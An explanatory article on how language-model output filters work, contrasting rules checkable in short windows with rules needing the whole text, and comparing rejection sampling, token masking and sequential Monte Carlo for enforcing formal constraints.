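# Local and global checks in filtering the output of language models

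## How an output filter works, and what local and global rules are

An output filter accepts, rejects or stops the text produced by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies place filters between the model and its users to block profanity, malformed data, broken code or dangerous instructions. The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words, and the most elaborate ones are language models themselves. Filters differ in cost, accuracy and how much text they read before deciding. The amount of text matters because some faults are contained in a single phrase, while others can be found only by comparing sentences that are far apart.

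### How a language model produces a draft

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives the example of a model that, after the words "The study found that", might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end of the text, or the text reaches a maximum length.

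The probability of a whole text is therefore a product with one factor per token:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens, and each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. A draft is a complete text from this loop that the filter has not yet decided on.

Operators can change how the program draws tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It gives dull, repetitive text, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens* that it can miss a very probable text that begins with a less probable word. Most systems sample instead, and adjust the randomness with a number called the temperature. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the program keeps only the four words above and rescales their probabilities, "participants"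 has 36% and "students" 14%. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 48% and 7%, and at 2 they become 31% and 19%. Keeping a fixed number of the most probable tokens, as here, is called top-k sampling. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a share p, so the set grows when the model's distribution is flat and shrinks when it is sharp.

The same request yields different drafts because the program samples each token. If one run draws "participants" and another draws "women", every later distribution depends on a different beginning, so the two texts diverge. Some variation remains even at temperature 0, where the program should always take the top token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of it to server load, which changes the number of requests in a batch. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware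 adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. Someone auditing a filter can therefore infer little from one acceptable answer about the next answer to the same request.

Plain sampling also never revises earlier tokens. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the text is often consistent, but no step checks the finished text for consistency. If the second sentence gives a closing time and the ninth requires a later one, the program cannot change the second.

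### Generate-and-test

Since drafts vary, a system can produce candidate outputs and keep only those that pass a check, a method called generate-and-test. The idea is as old as artificial intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, described it in general form in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They said that stating a problem means naming a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and that solving it means generating something that passes the test. Their example was chess, where a simple test can detect checkmate but nobody had a generator of winning strategies.

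Language models put their operators in a similar position. It is easy to tell whether a reply is valid computer code and much harder to guarantee that the model will write valid code every time. The loop runs as follows:

1. The model samples a draft.
2. The filter checks the draft.
3. If the draft passes, the system releases it.
4. If the draft fails, the system discards it and samples another, up to some limit. At the limit it sends a refusal or an error message.

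Many commercial filters stop after one round. *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, from AWS (Amazon's cloud-computing business), describes a word filter that replaces an offending response with a message the customer wrote in advance. The customer can also choose to let the text through and only receive a report of the match, which is an easy way to test a rule before enforcing it.

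Filtering gets more complicated when users want to read an answer while the model is still writing it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the synchronous mode, the system scans one or more chunks of the response before sending them, which adds some delay. In the asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk at once and scans in the background, so a user may see unsuitable text before the filter blocks the rest. The default interval between checks is 50 characters, or about eight or nine English words, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). A filter that rereads the earlier chunks at every check can relate more of the text than one that scores only the new chunk.

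An operator can also move part of the test into the generator. Newell and Simon illustrated this with the equation AX + B = CX + D. A crude generator proposes numbers for X, and the test substitutes them one by one. A better generator only rearranges the equation in ways that preserve its solutions, so it never generates most of the wrong answers. Dietterich and Bennett called this transformation "test incorporation" in *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving*. For language models, the corresponding choice is between rejection sampling, which discards whole drafts, and token masking, which blocks forbidden tokens as the model generates text.

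### The kinds of filter, and what each one reads

Word lists check the shortest stretches of text. AWS lets a customer enter up to 10,000 words or phrases of at most three words each, and its filter looks for exact matches. A pattern, usually a regular expression (a formula for strings of characters), is a little more flexible and can catch any run of sixteen digits that looks like a card number. Both typically check a few neighbouring words or characters and ignore the rest of the sentence. A list that forbids a competitor's name will therefore block a statement that the company has no connection with that competitor, as well as an advertisement for it.

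A parser checks whether a text fits a formal grammar, such as that of a programming language or of JSON, a common format for exchanging data. It reads the whole draft, because a bracket opened on the first line may not be closed until the last. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) uses a grammar for SQLite database test files that requires a fixed header at the top, well-formed blocks in the middle and a closing command at the end. A parser can therefore relate parts of a text at any distance, but it checks only their form. For example, a JSON parser would accept a correctly formatted booking record in which the guest leaves the hotel two days before arriving.

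A unit test runs a piece of program code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. It checks the program's behaviour, so a single test can involve code from both the top and the bottom of a file. Unit tests can miss errors on inputs that nobody chose to test. For example, a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000, but is wrong about 1900.

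Operators mostly use trained classifiers to check rules about meaning. A classifier learns from labelled examples to give a text a score, such as the likelihood that it is abusive. Some classifiers use an encoder model such as BERT, in which, as *From Tokens To Agents* explains, every token can draw on all the tokens before and after it. Such a classifier can relate the beginning of its input to the end. However, the service described in Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* accepts only 10,000 characters at a time by default, and customers have to split longer texts. A report of 25,000 characters becomes at least three inputs, none of which contains both the first page and the last, so the classifier misses any fault that shows only when the two are compared.

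A judging model is a general language model that receives the draft and a written rule and returns a verdict. It can take in as much as fits in its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. *From Tokens To Agents* gives the input limit of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, as 272,000 tokens, enough for a long novel. The guide also warns that the middle of a long input often gets less attention than either end, so a large window does not ensure that the judging model compares the passages that matter.

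One product often combines several of these. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists content filters for harmful material, word filters, and a filter for topics the customer wants to avoid, such as illegal investment advice from a bank's chatbot. An auditor therefore has to check how much text the filter reads for each rule.

### Local rules, global rules and coherence

The scope of a rule is the amount of text one must read, and the distance between its parts, to tell whether a draft breaks the rule. A filter can check a local rule, such as "Never print a card number", by reading short stretches of text one at a time. It must still go through the entire draft, but it doesn't need to keep earlier stretches in memory. A filter can check a global rule only by relating distant parts of the text or by reading it as a whole. Examples are "The summary must agree with the body of the report" and "Every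 bracket must have a partner".

Consider this notice, which a language model might write for a village newsletter:

> The pottery workshop takes place in the village hall on Saturday and begins at 10 a.m. The price includes clay and an apron. The session lasts four hours, with a short break for tea. You can park for free behind the library. The hall closes at 1 p.m. that day.

Each sentence is grammatical, polite and believable, but together they describe a workshop that ends at 2 p.m. in a building that closes at 1 p.m. Finding the conflict requires considering the start time, the length and the closing time together, because any two of them are compatible. A workshop that starts at 10 a.m. can finish before 1 p.m., and a four-hour workshop can finish by 1 p.m. if it starts at 9 a.m.

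The notice lacks global coherence, the property that all parts of a text can be true together and serve one line of events or argument. It would still lack it if the model had written "3 p.m." in the last sentence and then gone on for a page about the history of the library roof. All the statements could then be true together, but the page about the roof would not serve the announcement.

Self-contradiction is one fault that a filter for short stretches can miss. Another is a text whose parts are harmless and whose whole is not:

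> Marta teaches at the primary school on Mill Lane. Her husband works in another city on weekdays. She cycles home along the canal at about six. The spare key hangs behind the shed.

Any of these sentences could appear in a letter to a friend, but given together to a stranger, they amount to instructions for a burglar or a stalker. A check for contradictions would find none, because the text is coherent. The harm depends on that coherence, since the details are useful because they are all true of one person. The pottery notice would pass a check for harm even if the checker read all of it, because nothing in it endangers anyone. Catching either fault requires a filter that checks more than one sentence at a time, but the filter has to look for different things in each case. In Marta's case, it may also need to know who asked for the text and why.

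### False acceptance, false rejection and the threshold

A filter makes a false acceptance when it passes a draft that breaks the rule, and a false rejection when it refuses a draft that obeys the rule. Papers on classifiers often call a false acceptance a "false negative", because they use "positive" for a text that the classifier flags.

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 drafts, and people who have read all of them carefully find that 100 break the rule. The filter's decisions, with numbers made up for illustration, look like this:

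| | Filter passes the draft | Filter rejects the draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft obeys the rule | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Draft breaks the rule | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad drafts that pass, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of good drafts that the filter refuses, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The denominators are easy to mix up. Dividing the 20 bad drafts that passed by all 1,000 drafts gives 2%, which looks much better but mostly reflects how rare bad drafts were in this batch.

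A word list or a parser gives a yes-or-no result. A classifier gives a score, and its operator must choose a threshold, the score above which the filter rejects a draft. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter. In the example, it might then let only 8 bad drafts through but reject 120 good ones. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other only if good and bad drafts receive different scores. Suppose one version of the pottery notice says the hall closes at 1 p.m. and another says 3 p.m. A harm classifier that scores one sentence at a time should give the same score to the two sentences that give the closing time, and the other four sentences are identical. Any threshold strict enough to stop the faulty notice would almost certainly also stop the sound one.

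## Deciding how much text each rule needs to see

Changing the threshold cannot fix a filter that reads too little text, so it is best to decide how much text each rule needs before writing the check. This requires working out how many sentences a fault can involve, how far apart those sentences can be, and what the filter must store between them. For many rules, a short proof shows whether a given amount of text is enough, however good the classifier is.

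### The splicing argument

Suppose a filter judges each run of k consecutive sentences in a draft on its own and accepts the draft if every run is acceptable. Take two drafts that it accepts, u₁ x v₁ and u₂ x v₂, where x is a run of k − 1 sentences that they share. The filter must then also accept u₁ x v₂, which follows the first draft through the end of x and then continues with the rest of the second.

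To see why, suppose the spliced text contained a run that the filter had not already accepted. That run would have to include a sentence from u₁, a sentence from v₂, and all of x between them, making it at least k + 1 sentences long. The window holds only k sentences, so every run lies within u₁ x or within x v₂, and the filter accepted all of those runs in the original drafts.

Rogers and Pullum (2011), in *Aural Pattern Recognition Experiments and the Subregular Hierarchy*, call this property suffix substitution closure. They study the sound patterns that people and animals can recognise, so their theorem concerns strings of symbols, but sentences can be treated as symbols. They call a set of strings strictly local if a sliding window of some fixed length can recognise it. Rogers, Heinz and colleagues, in *Cognitive and Sub-Regular Complexity*, sketch a proof of the converse, that if a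 set is closed under these splices for a particular k, a window of length k can recognise it. So one pair of good texts with a bad splice rules out a window of that length, and if no such pair exists, the window is long enough.

Here are two notices for k = 2:

> The clinic opens only on weekdays. Call ahead to book. Wednesday is quietest.

> The clinic opens only at weekends. Call ahead to book. Saturday is quietest.

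Both are consistent, and they share one sentence. Splicing them gives:

> The clinic opens only on weekdays. Call ahead to book. Saturday is quietest.

The filter has already accepted both neighbouring pairs of sentences in this text. Its operator can make it reject the splice only by forbidding one of those pairs, which would also make it reject one of the sound notices. A window of three sentences would catch this splice, but would miss it if "Parking is free" were added in the middle. Since a writer can always add another harmless sentence, no fixed window works for drafts of every length.

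Adding up the scores of the runs doesn't help either. In a second faulty splice, the weekend clinic is quietest on Wednesday. Together the two faulty notices contain exactly the same pairs of neighbouring sentences as the two sound ones, so their scores have the same total. If both sound notices stay below the threshold, at least one faulty notice does too.

The argument does not apply to a window as long as the longest permitted draft, because nothing lies outside it. Rogers and Pullum note that any finite set of strings is strictly local for a large enough k. But storing a list of permitted runs becomes impractical as the window grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible runs of five words. *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints* (2017) describes the same difficulty in Markov models, which choose each item by looking at a fixed number of preceding items.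 Looking at more items takes exponentially more time and space, so the sequences usually lack global structure.

### Sentences built from overlapping runs of words

In *Markov Constraint as Large Language Model Surrogate*, Bonlarron and Régin generate text with constraint programming. In this method, a programmer declares variables, their permitted values and the conditions on them, and a solver searches for values that meet all the conditions. Here the solver builds sentences by joining n-grams, which are runs of n words taken from existing text. One n-gram can follow another if its first n − 1 words match the last n − 1 words of the other.

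In their example, the solver can finish "John sometimes sends letters to" with either "himself" or "herself". A check on runs of five words wrongly accepts "herself", because "sometimes sends letters to herself" is good English, perhaps from a sentence about Mary. A run must have at least six words to include both "John" and the pronoun.

Bonlarron and Régin also score each n-gram with a language model. An earlier version of the method scored only finished sentences, and more than 90% of them were poor. The new version discards weak n-grams during the search. At each step it also compares the running total of the scores with a limit proportional to the number of n-grams chosen so far, which allows an occasional unlikely n-gram but keeps the sentence as a whole probable. This let Bonlarron and Régin solve a real sentence-writing problem with runs of four words, where previous work had needed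 five. But each score still covers only a short run of words. The error in "John sometimes sends letters to herself" can't be detected from "sometimes sends letters to herself" alone, even with a better language model.

### Why checking every pair is not enough

A filter could instead compare each sentence with every other sentence, however far apart they are. This catches the spliced clinic notice, at a cost that grows with the square of the number of sentences. It does not catch this:

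> Ann is older than Ben. Ben is older than Cy. Cy is older than Ann.

The first two sentences are both true if Ann is 40, Ben 35 and Cy 30. Any other two can also both be true if the ages are rearranged. All three can't be true together, because Ann would have to be older than herself. The pottery notice has the same form.

Checking every group of three claims would still miss some contradictions. The claims that A is older than B, B is older than C, C is older than D, and D is older than A cannot all be true, but any three of them can. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that for any N of at least 3 there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not.

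They also describe a chain of claims whose consistency depends on every claim. In everyday terms, a text might describe a row of lamps by stating, for each lamp after the first, whether it is in the same state as the previous lamp or the opposite state. A final sentence states that the first and last lamps are in the same state. The description is consistent only if the word "opposite" occurs an even number of times. Changing any one "same" to "opposite" makes a consistent description contradictory, and removing any sentence from a contradictory description makes it consistent. A filter that checked every group of ten sentences would therefore pass a contradictory description of eleven sentences.

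Splitting a long draft in two creates a similar gap. He and colleagues point out that a conflict may lie within either half or only between the two, and checking each half separately misses the conflicts between them. The Microsoft service described earlier has this gap because it makes customers split long texts.

These proofs show what can happen, but not how often. In the test set that He and colleagues built from VitaminC, a collection of claims based on edits to Wikipedia, every planted contradiction is between two claims, so a perfect pairwise check would find them all. Conflicts among three or more statements seem more likely in schedules, budgets, family trees and itineraries, because the entries in these depend on each other.

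### Partial solutions and finished texts

In the theory of constraint satisfaction, local consistency is a family of conditions concerning whether a solver can extend partial solutions. This is a different problem from the one above, despite the similar name.

Take a triangle whose corners A, B and C must each be red or blue, with no two corners the same colour. It has no solution. Three conditions test how far a solver can get:

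- **Arc consistency** requires that, for every value of one variable, each other variable has a compatible value. The triangle passes. If A is red, B can be blue, and C can also be blue.
- **Path consistency** requires that every compatible pair of values for two variables leaves a suitable value for any third. The triangle fails, because a red A and a blue B leave no colour for C.
- **k-consistency** extends the idea to larger groups. Every acceptable assignment to k − 1 variables must leave a value for any further variable. Four points that must all differ, with three colours available, are path consistent but fail at k = 4.

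Now suppose a filter is given a finished colouring, with A red, B blue and C red. It can test the three sides separately, looking at only two corners each time, and it finds that A and C match. Any other finished colouring also fails on at least one side. Arc consistency did not detect that the puzzle was impossible, but this limitation doesn't affect a filter on finished colourings, which passes a bad colouring only if it never tests one of the sides.

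Local consistency matters while a program is still writing. Making A red and B blue breaks no constraint, but no continuation can then succeed. Token masking can reach the same kind of dead end. Bonlarron and Régin's solver avoids some of these dead ends by looking a few words ahead and discarding an n-gram if none of its continuations can score well enough. *Large Language Model Meets Constraint Propagation*, by Alexandre Bonlarron, Florian Régin and colleagues (2025), reports that a related system used the language model more efficiently overall, despite making additional model calls and, in some cases, backtracking more.

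The text about the three ages never gives anyone's age, which is why it may look like an exception, a finished text in which every pair passes. Its sentences are constraints, and the reader has to work out whether any ages satisfy them. If the text went on to give Ann's age as 40, Ben's as 35 and Cy's as 30, a filter could test "Cy is older than Ann" against two numbers and reject it. Without the numbers, the rule applies to the whole text and requires that some set of ages satisfy all three sentences at once. The pairwise filter never tests this.

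### Sorting the rules

A builder can find the scope of most rules with a few sample drafts, before choosing any software:

1. Split the requirement wherever it contains an "and". "Polite, under 200 words and consistent with the price list" is three rules, and only the last needs the price list.
2. Take a draft that breaks the rule and delete sentences for as long as the fault remains. What is left shows how many sentences the fault needs, and their places in the original draft show how far apart they can be. The pottery notice shrinks to three sentences, spread over the whole notice.
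3. Look for two good drafts with a bad splice. If they exist for a window of k sentences, that window is too short.
4. Choose the smallest check that relates everything the rule relates, and confirm that the filter really receives that much text in one piece.

Deletion works differently for some rules. If a draft is faulty because it lacks a safety warning, deleting text won't fix it, so the filter has to check that the warning is present. When harm comes from details combined, there may be no clear point at which to stop deleting. Each sentence removed from the note about Marta makes it a little less useful to a burglar, and someone has to decide how much detail is acceptable.

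The table gives the smallest check for common kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | Example | Smallest check |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words | Never name a competitor | A window as long as the longest forbidden phrase |
| Required words | Include the safety warning | One pass, noting whether the warning has appeared |
| Counts | Give exactly three recommendations | One pass with a counter |
| Order | Put the allergy warning before the first cooking step | One pass, noting whether the warning has appeared yet |
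| Nested format | Close every bracket with one of the same type | A parser with a list of the brackets still open |
| Agreement between distant parts | The session must end before the hall closes | All the related statements, gathered from the whole draft and tested together |
| Plot or argument | The conclusion must follow from the reasons given | A reading of the whole draft |
| Harm in the aggregate | The details must not add up to a burglar's guide | A reading of the whole draft, often with the request |

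The rows on required words, counts, order and brackets follow the hierarchy in Rogers and Pullum's paper, where each level needs more memory than the last. A window cannot enforce a required warning. Suppose one good draft has a long harmless passage followed by the warning, and another has the warning followed by the same passage. Joining the first draft to the second partway through the passage leaves only the passage, and a window check that accepts both drafts must accept this too, although the warning is gone. Listing the runs that occur anywhere in the draft solves this, but telling one warning from two widely separated ones takes a counter, because both drafts contain the same runs. Counting runs still doesn't check their order, since two drafts can contain the same runs equally often in a different sequence. Checking brackets takes memory that grows with the depth of nesting, so no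 fixed amount is enough for every draft.

A rule can relate words that are far apart and still take little computation to check. Rogers and Pullum discuss questions such as "Which problems did your professor say she thought were unsolvable?", where "problems" must agree with "were" however many words come between. The filter only needs to record which neighbouring pairs of words have occurred. Rogers and colleagues describe another check that takes little computation, for rules that forbid items from appearing in a particular order at any distance. To enforce a ban on a sequence of k items, the filter keeps track of up to k − 1 earlier ones. If the names and wording never varied, this check would catch the three ages, with a banned sequence for each order of the sentences. But ordinary prose can state the same fact in countless ways, so a program or a person must first extract the facts.

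A running record can even turn some global rules into local ones. Suppose that every quotation mark in a draft must have a partner, which requires an even number of marks. If the program labels each word "inside" or "outside" a quotation, the filter can check this rule by comparing neighbouring words. It checks that the draft starts and ends outside a quotation, and that the label changes at each mark and nowhere else. *From Regular to Strictly Locally Testable Languages* (2011) recalls a theorem of Medvedev's that, with suitable labels, a window of two is enough to check any rule a program can check with a fixed amount of memory. The number of different labels can become very large, however, and the paper studies how a wider window can reduce it.

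Splitting a requirement into parts helps because the hardest part sets the difficulty of the whole, while the easier parts can have their own simple checks. Rogers and colleagues report a classification of 109 word-stress patterns from the world's languages. A window of at most six symbols is enough for 81 of them, and no window is enough for the other 28. Nearly all the patterns they analysed further were combinations of simple rules. The same method can be applied to a chatbot's rules, though we shouldn't expect the same proportions.

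### How often models break local and global rules

Scope also affects how often the model breaks a rule in the first place. Weng, Weng and Cheng, in *CTGBench*, a paper for a Stanford course, tested this with 348 prompt templates. In the 101 local templates, the preceding few tokens are enough to judge the next one, as in "start every word with A". In the 97 global templates, only the complete text settles the matter, as in "write exactly 20 words". The remaining 150 are hybrids with one constraint of each kind. Filling in topics, letters and numbers produced 7,740 prompts, and the comparison of five models used 1,837 of them. Two of the models are Llama models that Meta released in 2024, one is DeepSeek-V3.1 from 2025, and the other two are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026. The table gives the share of answers that met the constraints:

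| Model | Local | Global | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9% | 11.1% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.3% | 22.8% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.2% | 15.0% | 13.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.6% | 24.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.2% | 45.2% | 25.1% |

No model passed more than 25.1% of the hybrid prompts. Weng and colleagues find this striking because the models did much better on each kind of constraint alone. Much of the drop is expected, since a model must satisfy two constraints at once. If success on one were independent of success on the other, Sonnet 4.6 would pass 65.6% × 24.6%, or 16.1%, which is almost exactly its actual score. Opus 4.6 scored below its estimate of 34%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored above its own. These estimates are rough because the hybrid prompts are not simply pairs of the others.

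A short program could check 1,784 of the 1,837 prompts exactly, which may be the more useful figure for someone building a filter. The models often failed at global rules that are trivial to test, such as word counts. A filter that checked only whether the text read well would miss many of these failures. The failed answers averaged 2.42 on a scale from 1 to 3 for coherence and relevance, compared with 2.90 for the successful ones. Asked for a sentence in which every word ends in "-ly", Opus 4.6 wrote "Yearly supply naturally flows slowly, steadily, orderly, downwardly", which breaks the rule at "flows".

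Weng and colleagues also trained the two Llama models on answers that had passed the checks. The smaller model gained 19.4 percentage points on local constraints and 3.3 on global ones. The larger one gained 6.2 points on local constraints and lost 1.3 on global ones.

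## Enforcing formal rules: discarding whole drafts or blocking single tokens

Training did little to help the two Llama models follow global rules, so an operator usually has to enforce rules while the system runs. This is easiest when a program can check the rule, as with valid JSON, correct SQL (a language for querying databases) or a sentence that must contain certain words. Discarding whole drafts (rejection sampling) can take thousands of attempts. Blocking single tokens (token masking) is fast, but it changes which valid texts the model produces, and some of the output is still invalid.

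### The target distribution

Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes the text x, and let C be the rule. The target is the model's distribution conditioned on the rule:

p(x | C) = p(x) · 1{x satisfies C} / Z

The factor 1{…} equals 1 for a valid text and 0 for an invalid one. Z is the total probability of all valid texts, which is also the chance that a single draft passes. Under this distribution, invalid texts never occur, and valid texts keep their relative probabilities under the original model.

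The relative probabilities matter because many different outputs can satisfy a formal rule. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about the weather by writing a function call, a line of code that requests data from another program. For a question about New York, a call for the weather in Paris is just as valid as the right one. Only the model's probabilities make the New York call more likely, and a method that distorts them may remove that advantage.

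*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) also studies the easier problem of finding any valid text that the model could have written. One such text may be enough for someone who wants a proof or a working program.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling hits the target exactly. A valid text x can be the first draft, with probability p(x), or the second draft after one failure, with probability (1 − Z)p(x), and so on. The sum is

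p(x) · (1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …) = p(x) / Z

which is the target probability. The average number of drafts is 1/Z, but the number varies a lot. If 1% of drafts pass, the average is 100, yet about 37% of requests need more than 100 drafts and 5% need more than 300.

The longer the text, the more drafts it takes to get a valid one. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) consider a model with a constant chance e of an error at each token, so that a draft of d tokens passes with probability (1 − e)^d. With an error rate of 1%, a text of 200 tokens takes about 7 drafts on average, and one of 1,000 tokens takes about 23,000. For the SQLite test files described earlier, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues drew 500 drafts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and only 2 followed the grammar. At that rate, 100 valid files would take about 25,000 drafts.

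ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures) saves some of this work. It records each failed draft and subtracts that draft's probability from the model's distribution, so the same failure cannot occur twice. This helps if a few errors account for most failures. When there are very many ways to fail, as in long texts, ASAp is hardly faster than plain rejection sampling.

### How token masking distorts probabilities

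Token masking enforces the rules during generation, without waiting for a complete draft. Before each token, a program finds the tokens that would make a valid text impossible, sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the others. Dang, Song and colleagues note in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) that OpenAI's programming interface and open-source tools such as Outlines and XGrammar work this way.

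They show the distortion with a small example. A model writes three bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the rule requires exactly one 1. Three of the eight equally likely strings are valid, so Z is 3/8 and rejection sampling needs 8/3 drafts on average, or about 2.7.

With token masking, the first bit can be 0 or 1, because both can lead to a valid string. Each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 1, the program blocks every further 1, so the string must be 100. After a 0, the second bit can be 0 or 1, and it determines the third.

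| String | Rejection sampling | Token masking |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 010 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The string 100 comes out too often because the mask does not account for how many drafts would have failed later. Without a mask, one in four drafts that begin with 1 is valid, compared with one in two that begin with 0. To match the target, the program would have to multiply the probability of each next token by the chance that an unmasked continuation from there is valid. Token masking replaces this chance with 1 whenever it is above zero.

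The error can be much larger. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) describes a model for which only the texts "a" and "ba" are valid. The model begins with "a" 60% of the time and with "b" 40% of the time. After "a" it stops with probability 10%, and after "b" it writes "a" and stops with probability 1%. Rejection sampling returns "ba" in about 6% of cases (0.4% / (6% + 0.4%)), while token masking returns it in 40%.

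In ordinary prose, token masking can produce gibberish. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may exceed five characters. Under this rule, a masked model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". It must then end the word, although it gives nearly all the probability to "age". Melcer and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, to summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a". Token masking let the model begin words that it could not finish, so it wrote of "investiging computionl modeles" and replaced some letters with Cyrillic lookalikes.

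### When token masking runs out of length

Token masking can also produce invalid text. The usual mask allows a token if some valid text of any length could follow it, but every real system has a length limit. A model writing JSON can open one brace after another, and the mask allows each one because the model could still close them all later, but if the model reaches the limit before closing them, the output is invalid.

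Dang and colleagues measured how often outputs fail in this kind of setting, using 1,000 requests from xLAM, a collection of function-calling tasks, and a limit of 128 tokens. Even when the system kept 16 partial drafts at a time, only 95.4% of the masked JSON outputs were valid.

Their remedy, globally constrained decoding, blocks any token after which the model could no longer finish within the limit. It works on rules written as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state at each token and accepts the text if it ends in an accepting state. For the three bits, the states could be "no 1 yet", "one 1" and "more than one 1", and only "one 1" is accepting. The program makes two passes:

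1. The backward pass starts at the length limit and marks the accepting states. It then moves back one position at a time and marks each state from which some token leads to a marked state. The marks show, for every position, which states still leave enough room to finish.
2. The forward pass runs while the model writes. It tracks the state of the text so far and works out the state that each possible next token would lead to.
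3. The program blocks every token that leads to an unmarked state.

If three braces are open and the model has room for only three more tokens, each a single character, the program allows only closing braces. With this program, all outputs in the xLAM experiment were valid. Generation took only 1.10 times as long as without any constraint, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary token masking.

In the simplest kind of automaton, each token leads from a state to exactly one next state, but such automata can become too large to build. For the SQL grammar that Dang and colleagues used, an automaton of this kind that read single characters needed 57,263 states, and their computer ran out of memory when building one that read tokens. They therefore made their method work with automata that can follow several paths at once, which needed only 31,858 states to read tokens.

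Globally constrained decoding does not correct the distorted probabilities. In the three-bit example, it blocks the same tokens as ordinary masking, so it also returns 100 half the time.

### Estimating the chance of success

To correct the probabilities, the program needs the chance that each continuation turns out valid. Computing this exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all the valid texts the model could still write. Dang and colleagues estimate it with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model that moves between hidden states and draws each token from the current state alone. Later tokens depend on the past only through that state, so the program can add up the probabilities of all continuations in one backward pass.

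The hidden Markov model is first trained to imitate two million samples drawn from the language model. The program then combines the hidden Markov model's states with those of the automaton. The backward pass works as before, but it records the total probability of all valid continuations instead of a yes or no. In the three-bit example, a perfect imitation would give 1/4 after a first 1 and 1/2 after a first 0. Multiplying each by 1/2, the probability of that first bit, and rescaling gives the correct shares, 1/3 and 2/3.

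In practice, a hidden Markov model only roughly approximates a language model, so Dang and colleagues mix its estimates with the language model's own probabilities. The output is still always valid and usually closer to the target, but each token takes 3 to 10 times as long as in unconstrained generation, depending on the number of hidden states.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the remaining error by writing many partial drafts, or particles, side by side. At each position it takes three steps:

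1. **Propose.** Extend every partial draft by one token, using token masking or one of the look-ahead methods.
2. **Weight.** Give each partial draft a weight that makes up for the difference between the model's probabilities and those used for the proposal. With token masking, the weight is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens before rescaling.
3. **Resample.** Draw a new set of partial drafts from the old one, with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Drafts with low weights tend to disappear, and others are copied.

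If we run the three-bit problem with 1,000 particles, about 500 begin with 1 and 500 with 0. Those that begin with 1 must continue with 0, which the model gave a probability of 1/2, so their weight is 1/2. The others can continue with either bit, so their weight is 1. Resampling leaves about 333 that begin with 1 and 667 that begin with 0. The last bit is forced for all of them and gives them the same weight, so each of the three valid strings ends up with about a third of the particles. The draft that ended in "mortg" would get a weight close to zero, and resampling would probably discard it.

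The shares approach the target as the number of particles grows. With a single particle, resampling corrects nothing.

Dang and colleagues tested how many particles each proposal needs on two tasks, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writing the outputs. On xLAM, an output counted as correct if it called the right function with the right arguments. On Spider, a set of questions to translate into SQL, a query counted as correct if it returned the same result as the reference query. The xLAM figures come from their conference poster and are for the largest hidden Markov model they tried. They used the smallest for Spider.

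| Task and particles | Token masking | Globally constrained decoding | With hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM in JSON, 1 | 66.4% | not listed | 66.5% |
| xLAM in JSON, 4 | 69.3% | not listed | 70.5% |
| xLAM in JSON, 16 | 69.7% | not listed | 71.6% |
| Spider, 1 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| Spider, 4 | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| Spider, 8 | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

With 4 particles, the hidden Markov model gave better results on xLAM than token masking with 16. But these comparisons are based on the number of particles, not time, and the largest hidden Markov model makes generating each token about ten times slower. On Spider with 8 particles, globally constrained decoding alone achieved almost all of the gain with little extra computation, so it seems the sensible first choice for someone who already uses token masking.

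On a third task, the 2019 model GPT-2 Large had to write a sentence containing three to five given words. Here Dang and colleagues used the hidden Markov model for the weights as well as the proposals. The resulting sentences overlapped substantially more with reference sentences than sentences produced with token masking did.

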